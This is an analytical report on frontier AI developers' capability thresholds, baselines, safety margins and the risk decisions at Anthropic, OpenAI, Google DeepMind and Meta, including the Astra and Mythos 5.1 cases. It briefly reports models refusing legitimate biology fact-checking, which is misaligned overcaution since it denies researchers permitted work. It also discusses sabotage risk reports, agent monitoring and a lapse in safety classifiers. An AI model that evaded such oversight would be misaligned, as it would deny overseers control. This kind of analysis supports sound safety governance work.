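Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Its table covers two kinds of weapon, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. thezvi finds the omission odd but accepts that one could argue cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough. That argument is weaker now that models can take over a well-secured simulated network for a few hundred dollars. Anthropic says that its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it considers most important and that other policies deal with the rest.

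OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws useful to attackers. A model would reach the Critical threshold if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

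These definitions don't mention the attacker's skill, because the model does the work itself. They come closer to describing a model's maximum capability, although they still set a level that would be enough for harm. They are easier to test than the biological thresholds because evaluators can run the model alone, but they are less suited to attacks in which a person and a model work together. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also warns that AI could boost human attackers enormously before it automated their work.

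The warning about human attackers fits the recorded cases, in which people chose the targets and stepped in when needed. OpenAI's wording may still cover such cases. OpenAI writes that removing bottlenecks *includes* automation, so a model that removed a bottleneck by helping a person could arguably cross the threshold too.

Meta is the only one of the four to include money or time in its cyber thresholds. One covers break-ins at organisations with typical security that cause mass casualties or major financial loss, for significantly less money or time than would otherwise be possible. Another covers flaws in popular software that would take a team of experts a month or more to find, and a third covers large-scale fraud. Cheap, repeated attempts have been the main advantage for real attackers so far, so considering money and time seems to describe the danger better than considering only whether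 an attack is new, although Meta does not quantify "significantly less".

### How the baseline moves the line

A model's uplift depends on what people could do without it. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anything those 2023 models could do would count as uplift under the first two baselines but not under Anthropic's.

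For novices, the gap between 2021 and 2023 is probably small, since the early studies found little measurable help from 2023 models. The gap would matter much more if the baseline kept moving. On the invented scale, suppose the task requires 40 points and a developer counts a gain of 15 or more as significant. Novices get 20 points with 2021 tools, and each new model, starting with Model 1 in 2023, gives them another seven.

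| Model | Novice's score | Gain over 2021 tools | Gain over Model 1 | Gain over previous tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 27 | 7 | – | 7 |
| Model 2 | 34 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Model 3 | 41 | 21 | 14 | 7 |
| Model 4 | 48 | 28 | 21 | 7 |

Model 3 is the first model that lets novices do the task. A developer that uses the 2021 baseline finds a gain of 21 points and applies stronger safeguards in time. With the 2023 baseline, the gain is 14 points, just below the threshold, and the developer doesn't apply them until Model 4. If the baseline rises with every release, the gain is always seven points and no model crosses the threshold, even though together the models have taken novices from half of what they needed to more than enough.

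Each of those assessments would be accurate, because each model adds only a little. Wallace and colleagues warned about this problem with open-weight releases. The problem is worse with several developers, because each can count the others' latest models as part of the baseline.

This could happen under Meta's framework. When Meta decides which catastrophic outcomes to include, it asks whether people could bring them about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Yet it defines an uplift study as one whose control group can use textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". If Meta used that definition for every release, it would measure the gains in the last column of the table.

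Meta's cyber thresholds are ambiguous too. They compare an attack's cost with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", and Meta defines Frontier AI as a highly capable model that Meta is developing. Taken literally, the baseline would include every rival's models, though Meta may well not intend this.

### Should the baseline stay fixed forever?

There is a good argument for taking newer models into account. If anyone can already download Model 3 and run it without safeguards, a developer that keeps Model 4 from novices may prevent very little harm. Withholding Model 4 would also disadvantage people who want to use it for ordinary work.

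Google DeepMind first decides whether a model has reached a critical level, using a baseline without generative AI. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and only at this stage considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a similar model is already available with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk.

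This is better than a moving baseline because the company first has to acknowledge that the model is dangerous, but it doesn't remove the problem. Three developers could each admit that their models had crossed the threshold and then cite the other two as a reason to release, in which case the developer with the weakest safeguards would in effect set the standard for everyone.

Anthropic gives a related reason for its February 2026 rewrite. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that a developer that paused alone might leave the world less safe, because less careful developers would set the pace. Its table therefore has one column for what Anthropic plans to do itself and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if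 other developers don't. The thresholds still mark where Anthropic thinks the danger begins, but it no longer commits to a definite response when a model reaches one.

A fixed baseline also becomes harder to use over time. Nobody can recreate the internet of 2021, and study participants may have spent years learning from AI models. Once Model 3 has crossed the threshold, every better model will too, so the comparison no longer distinguishes them. Developers then need further thresholds for more serious harms or other attackers, as OpenAI has with its Critical threshold. These problems are reasons to add higher thresholds while keeping the pre-AI baseline.

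Different baselines may make sense for different risks. For AI research, OpenAI uses a 2024 baseline, and its High threshold is a model that helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Whatever date a developer uses, it needs to state that date and keep it the same from one model to the next, but Anthropic states no date for known weapons.

### Why do companies avoid exact numbers?

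Anthropic says it can't specify in advance exactly which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because AI is developing too quickly. It prefers to require a strong argument that the model is safe. This leaves room for better tests, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

A numerical safety margin can look precise even when nobody can measure it, as happened with an early version of Anthropic's policy. That version included a sixfold buffer for how far a model could be scaled up before it might reach the next threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one confidently.

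Google DeepMind says the science of assessing AI risk is still developing and that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Meta builds its thresholds around the outcomes it wants to prevent, arguing that these will stay the same while the capabilities that could cause them keep changing. It also withholds the individual steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance openness with security.

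The security argument is a good reason to withhold a list of bottlenecks, but not to withhold the size of uplift that would count as significant, since a figure such as "twice the success rate on our proxy task" would tell an attacker nothing useful. Developers have published such figures elsewhere. Anthropic set ratios of 2.8 and 5 for its written-plan trials in 2025, and Amazon's researchers decided on a minimum improvement before they ran their study. Anthropic's ratios had problems, but outsiders could identify those problems because the company had committed to specific numbers.

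The frameworks set much more exact thresholds for AI research. Models meet Anthropic's threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. A model meets one of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

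Google DeepMind gives a reason that may explain the difference. Outsiders may work much harder to draw out most dangerous capabilities than the company does in its tests. But it doesn't expect anyone to work much harder at AI research than it does, so it can watch its own progress. A company can't observe how much a model helps people trying to build weapons the way it can with its own staff, so exact thresholds for weapons are harder to justify, though not impossible.

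Meta publishes a numerical threshold for cybersecurity. It gives a model ten attempts at each simple capture-the-flag task and counts the task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. If the model solves less than 75% of the tasks in every category, Meta concludes that the model poses moderate risk or lower. If all the tasks were equally hard, a model would reach 75% by succeeding in about 13% of single attempts, because ten attempts would then all fail about 25% of the time.

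A model that scores 75% or higher in any category goes on to harder and more realistic tests, and Meta won't deploy it until those are finished. The threshold is therefore used to rule out danger with little effort, and doesn't measure how much capability is enough for harm. This is a sensible use of a threshold, because it only has to be low enough that a model scoring below it is very unlikely to be dangerous.

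### How do outsiders rate the frameworks?

The most detailed outside assessment, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), graded all twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

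Two of the most common gaps are that companies generally did not state a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or say what capability would make them pause development. The first criticism is partly unfair for biological thresholds, because Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support a number. It is fairer for cybersecurity, where there are more data and attempts are easy to count.

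The scores predate the new versions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so they may not describe the current texts well. On pausing, Anthropic and Meta have moved further from what the assessors wanted. Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do, and Meta has replaced "Stop". OpenAI still says in its 2025 text that it will halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

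### What do public rules say?

The companies' definitions of catastrophe differ from the legal ones. Anthropic uses the word in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. Similarly, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's definition, which puts the number of victims in the thousands. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

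For CBRN weapons, SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance", which describes the quality of the help rather than the gain it provides. Amazon's study showed that the two can differ. The law partly deals with this by excluding information that people could get in a substantially similar form from a public source "other than a foundation model". This sets a baseline without modern AI, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

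The cyber part of the definition is narrower because it covers a model that carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Many of the attacks people have carried out with AI so far would probably not qualify, even if they caused enough damage, because a person was directing the model.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries and covered harm that a model "materially enabled". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

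The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to describing risk in terms of uplift. Its description of CBRN risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing their potential impact. The increase in impact covers experts and states that could already cause harm, whom some company thresholds miss. The Code doesn't specify how large a change counts as significant or give a date for the baseline, but it requires developers to define measurable levels of risk for each model, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

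American federal guidance is voluntary. In January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The term "dual-use foundation model" comes from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked a few days after NIST published the draft. The order's examples of dangerous capabilities included "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons. Its definition also covered models that someone could easily modify to have such a capability, so a model that refused dangerous requests could still meet the definition.

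None of these texts specifies what test score is too high. California leaves the thresholds to the companies, but a large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it sets and assesses them. It must then follow that framework or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives it a reason to keep its thresholds vague. Anyone with the results can see whether a developer broke a promise to act when a model doubles novices' success rate on a particular task, but a promise to act on "significant" help leaves the developer far more room to argue.

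## How does a test result become a decision that the line has been crossed?

Most frameworks define their thresholds in words such as "significant" or "meaningful", so a test score alone can't prove that a model has crossed one. People at the company have to study the results and decide. In cybersecurity they can sometimes reach a firm answer within weeks, but in biology they have mostly remained unsure.

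### From a score to a judgement

OpenAI uses two kinds of test. Its "scalable evaluations" are automated, so staff can run them on every model that might reach a new capability threshold. Each of these evaluations has its own indicative threshold. Its "deep dives" are slower and provide more evidence on whether the automated results are right. They include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside evaluators.

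OpenAI staff put the automated results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, such as a weakness in a test's method. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, then has three main options. It can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI's senior leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

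The group considers all the evidence, so a score above the indicative threshold doesn't by itself mean the line has been crossed. If every score is below the threshold, the group may decide that no further investigation is needed. Where OpenAI sets the threshold can therefore determine whether a model gets further scrutiny.

OpenAI wants its tests to have high recall and high precision. Recall is the share of dangerous models (those that have crossed the capability threshold) that a test flags, and precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous.

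| Indicative threshold | Dangerous models flagged | Other models flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set low | 9 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 90% | 25% |
| Set high | 6 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 60% | 75% |

With the low setting, the company has to do deep dives on 36 models, and 27 of them are false alarms. With the high setting, it does only eight deep dives but misses four dangerous models. A deep dive can correct a false alarm, but a missed model may not get one. A company that can do the extra work should therefore set the indicative threshold low.

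Google DeepMind's framework has also used "early warning" evaluations, with an alert threshold low enough to warn the company if a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. An alert means the company should prepare, even if the model is not yet dangerous. OpenAI has a similar rule that staff start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a capability threshold, before anyone makes a formal decision.

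Meta comes closer to deciding by a number alone, but only when it clears models that score below 75% on simple hacking exercises. Models that score higher take harder tests, and people still have to judge those results. A fixed score is quick to apply and easy for outsiders to check, but it stops saving work once every new model exceeds it.

### Showing a capability and ruling it out

One convincing success can show that a model has a capability, but evaluators can only rule a capability out by arguing from failures, which are much weaker evidence. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, gives the example of a model that guesses someone's password just by looking at them. Anyone would find that alarming, but a model that can't do it may still be dangerous in other ways.

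Duvenaud described how he and a team at Anthropic considered thresholds that combined several skills, such as a certain level of hacking ability with a certain level of planning. After months of work, they concluded they couldn't defend these combinations and built more realistic tests instead. They still did not know exactly where to set the thresholds.

Showing that a model has a dangerous capability is also hard in biology, because evaluators have only proxy tasks. A model could pass every one, and evaluators could still doubt that it can do the real task. In cybersecurity, evaluators can test a model on real software, and a model that finds an unknown flaw and writes a working exploit plainly has that skill.

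Many results therefore fall between the two, and the developer reports that it "cannot rule out" the capability. This phrase describes the evidence more than the model. The model may have done very well, or the tests may have been too easy to reveal its limits.

### How wide must a safety margin be?

A developer that waits until a model tests at the capability threshold will often act too late. Its tests may understate what attackers could get out of the model, its models may improve before the next test, and safeguards take time to build. A simple formula for the safety margin is:

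*margin* = *r* × (*t* + *b*) + *e*

Here *r* is how much models improve each month, *t* is the number of months between tests, *b* is the number of months needed to build safeguards, and *e* is how far the tests understate the model. On the invented scale where a novice needs 40 points of help, suppose models improve by two points a month, tests happen every three months, safeguards take two months to build, and the tests understate the model by five points. The margin is 2 × (3 + 2) + 5 = 15 points, so the developer should act when a model scores 25. If tests happen every six months, the margin grows to 21 points and the developer should act at 19.

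In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. Better elicitation reduces *e*, but in the example the longer interval adds six points to the margin, more than even perfect elicitation could remove. Anthropic was then relying on rough predictions of how fast its models would improve. It thought this posed little risk while progress was fairly smooth, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

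When a capability grows exponentially, the margin has to be a ratio. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for the length of cyber tasks implies growth of about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six. Leaving aside the other parts of the margin, a developer that wants safeguards in place before models can do 10-hour tasks would have to act at about 6.4 hours if it tests every three months and at about 4.1 hours if it tests every six. Even these margins would fail if a model improved much faster than the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did.

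Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, analysed how far test results lag behind a model's true ability. They ranked tests by the level of danger each can detect, and took the highest level detected as the estimate. They also assumed that a model never passes a test above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of detecting that a model at level *y* has crossed a threshold *y*\* is:

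1 − e^(−*k*(*y* − *y*\*))

The constant *k* is larger when the tests are more sensitive. If *k* is 0.2 per point and the threshold is 40, the tests have no chance of detecting a crossing for a model exactly at 40, a 63% chance for a model at 45, and an 86% chance for a model at 50. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of a warning by the time a model reaches 40 would therefore have to set the alert at 25.

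Doubling *k* would halve this margin. Bova and colleagues suggest balancing tests near the current frontier with tests for more severe dangers, because the latter tests limit how long a sudden jump can go unnoticed. They acknowledge that *k* is hard to estimate. They also assume there are no false alarms, so their model can't be used to determine when a developer is being too cautious.

### Claude Opus 4

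In May 2025, Anthropic's policy still tied capability thresholds to fixed sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company assessed this risk with written-plan trials, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, several question sets and a test of evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders.

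The result of Anthropic's small written-plan trial was too close to the preset limit to settle whether Opus 4 provided the level of help that called for ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not shown that the model crossed this threshold, but it could not rule that out, so it released the model with those safeguards. They included classifiers, separate systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

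Anthropic later said that it had introduced these safeguards at reasonable cost, which makes a precautionary decision much easier. But the safeguards did not cover every use of the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in the company's August 2026 Risk Report that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are probably easier to trace than anonymous members of the public, but this was still an eleven-month gap in the main safeguard.

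### OpenAI's biology safeguards

OpenAI acted on a forecast that its models would reach the High threshold for biology. In June 2025, as they approached it, the company set out plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls. The following month it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

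A year later, OpenAI still said it was "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Once a company has treated one model as High, it has little reason to treat a more capable successor differently. The precaution can therefore continue for years without anyone showing that a model has the capability.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests that showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. It called the results preliminary and published no scores.

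OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and started monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. It also said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically over cyber concerns.

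Acting before it was sure meant that OpenAI had to divert computing power and delay research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the models being monitored. In mid-August, a significant number of research workloads were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face, so the finding about Astra accounts for only part of the monitoring and delays.

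On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had worried that Astra might have scored perfectly on ExploitBench because it had encountered the flaws in training, so it built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed that summer. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits.

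This is much stronger evidence than anyone has published for a biological threshold, because Astra succeeded against real software. OpenAI took only 25 days to go from being unable to rule out the capability to concluding that Astra had it. But one version of the Critical threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems without human intervention, and the published examples cover only a few systems, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra strictly met that definition. OpenAI considered all the evidence together and chose the more cautious answer.

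OpenAI also had a commercial interest. According to Fortune (2026), it sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a crucial source of revenue. A Critical label delays a release, but it also shows customers that the model is very good at finding flaws. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI had promised to halt work on a Critical model, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted its large training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. Four days later, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but in mid-August it was still promising to do so.

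### Why Anthropic stopped naming the decisive tests

By February 2026, Anthropic had found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

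Anthropic had looked for better evidence, including by supporting a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped to use each threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act, but being able to say only "we can't rule it out" weakened its case.

The same problem arose with Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Earlier that month, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out had become harder and more subjective than it would like. For that reason, it had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a useful kind of safety margin because the decision to write a report no longer depends on a doubtful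 measurement.

According to GovAI, another reason for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, since doing so could have led to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The new policy weakens that incentive, but it also means that a declaration has fewer consequences.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its current policy requires each report to describe the threat models, the evidence about what the AI models can do, and the safeguards and how well they work. The report must also estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is only one part of this argument. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models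 already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve it too.

The August 2026 report covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July. For known weapons, Anthropic conservatively assumes that its best models could help a novice. It argues that its classifiers, access controls and security keep the risk low, though not negligible. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic also rated the risk from novel weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty.

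This approach gives Anthropic less reason to determine exactly what its models can do. In September it said it may spend less time assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. That is a reasonable use of limited staff, but the safety argument then depends on the safeguards working everywhere, so the unfiltered contractor conversations were a serious weakness.

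A well-structured written argument can also be poor. METR examined the first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic has to seek such a review only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one, but thezvi notes that it did not for the August report.

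### What can the latest biology tests establish?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists the scores that the company considers notable for known biological weapons.

| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
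| Evading checks on DNA orders | All 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

The first score barely passes. When Anthropic updated the software for the Virology Capabilities Test, two older models' scores changed by three or four points, which reversed their ranking. If the virology tasks are as sensitive to software changes, the difference between 0.81 and 0.79 means very little. Anthropic also plans to drop the DNA test because it increasingly doubts that passing shows a design would work biologically.

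The company concluded that these results support the view that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" its threshold for known weapons. It doesn't make this decision by counting passes. The card's opening summary says more firmly that the model has this capability, while a later section says it is hard to be fully confident either way. A reader who saw only the summary could think the company had confirmed the capability, when it was taking a precaution.

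For novel weapons, Anthropic relied mainly on experts, who used the model to develop attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. The biology experts' median rating was 2, and no expert gave a 4. Two of the chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it a 0. These differences may reflect how each expert used the model as much as what it can do.

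In a separate exercise, biologists paired with experts in using AI had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

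Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this exercise. It still judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists in its threshold, because the model's new ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor, and it tended to make mistakes that only experts would catch. The two findings are compatible, since a plant disease specialist isn't necessarily one of the world's few hundred leading experts, but the exercise is some evidence against Anthropic's conclusion. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the decision depends mostly on failures observed in red-teaming.

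In June, Anthropic had already called the same judgement "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It judged that neither Mythos 5 nor the general release of the 5.1 model had crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but it applied expanded biology safeguards to both, which provides a safety margin that nobody can quantify.

OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 includes several newer tests, which Turner quotes. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But 21 results are very few. If each were a yes-or-no question with even odds, random guessing would get 15 or more right about 4% of the time. OpenAI calls this test exploratory, along with another on inventing new methods in computational biology.

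OpenAI doesn't yet have an indicative threshold for the card's simulated laboratory project. Evaluators can use the result to compare future models, but the Safety Advisory Group can't yet use it to conclude that a model has come too close to a capability threshold.

OpenAI also asked two leading pandemic scientists to look for dangerous ideas with a version of the model that did not refuse. They used short, open-ended requests, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, and found that the model had difficulty combining known concepts into new threats. This is useful evidence about someone who hopes the model will supply the idea, but weak evidence about a specialist who already has one. None of these tests can establish that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help.

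### What does a mistake cost?

A developer that can't be sure has to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the safeguards to the developer and legitimate users. Safeguards are worth having when:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose filters cost 1 unit and would prevent 100 units of harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the chance that it is dangerous is above 1%, or above 2% if they would prevent only half of that harm. If stopping work on the model would cost 30 units and prevent all of the harm, it is worth doing if the chance is above 30%.

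The same evidence can justify an easy precaution but not a burdensome one. This helps explain why developers have been willing to add filters when they couldn't rule out a danger, but more reluctant to commit to stopping development. A decision that a model "may have crossed the line" is therefore incomplete without a statement of what should follow.

Safeguards hinder legitimate users, because biologists and security researchers often ask the same questions that an attacker would. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a biosecurity researcher describes asking AI agents to fact-check a review paper. Nearly every model refused at some point, and the researcher finished the checking by hand. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complains that Fable 5 handed users over to a weaker model for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions.

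OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to be more disruptive at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt defensive security work and even tasks that seemed unrelated to security. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity because of the model's greater abilities, and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests. Both companies plan to reduce these errors as their safeguards improve, so much of the disruption from acting too early may be temporary.

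A model can still be too permissive after its developer has decided to add safeguards. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99% of safe biology requests correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refused more than 90%. Acting too late is harder to fix, because a developer can't take back help people have already received or weights it has published.

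### Does precaution hide weak measurement?

Some critics think developers now act so early that they no longer have to show what their models can do. When Anthropic applies similar safeguards on both sides of a threshold, outsiders can't easily see what the threshold changes or which result would have led to a different decision. GovAI also objects that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

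Anthropic replies that the science of evaluation can't yet give definitive answers, and that its reports explain its reasoning in more detail than before. It also says independent bodies should ultimately judge companies' safety arguments. OpenAI replies that it announced its doubts about Astra before it had finished testing because it thought the public and security researchers should know about the possible change.

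The replies justify acting before the evidence is complete, but they don't excuse a developer from gathering the rest. OpenAI kept testing Astra after adding safeguards and reached a firmer conclusion within a month. Testing takes longer in biology, but safeguards give a developer time to run larger trials there too. Before each trial, the developer could also state which results would lead it to relax or strengthen the safeguards. Outsiders could then tell whether the trial affected the decision.
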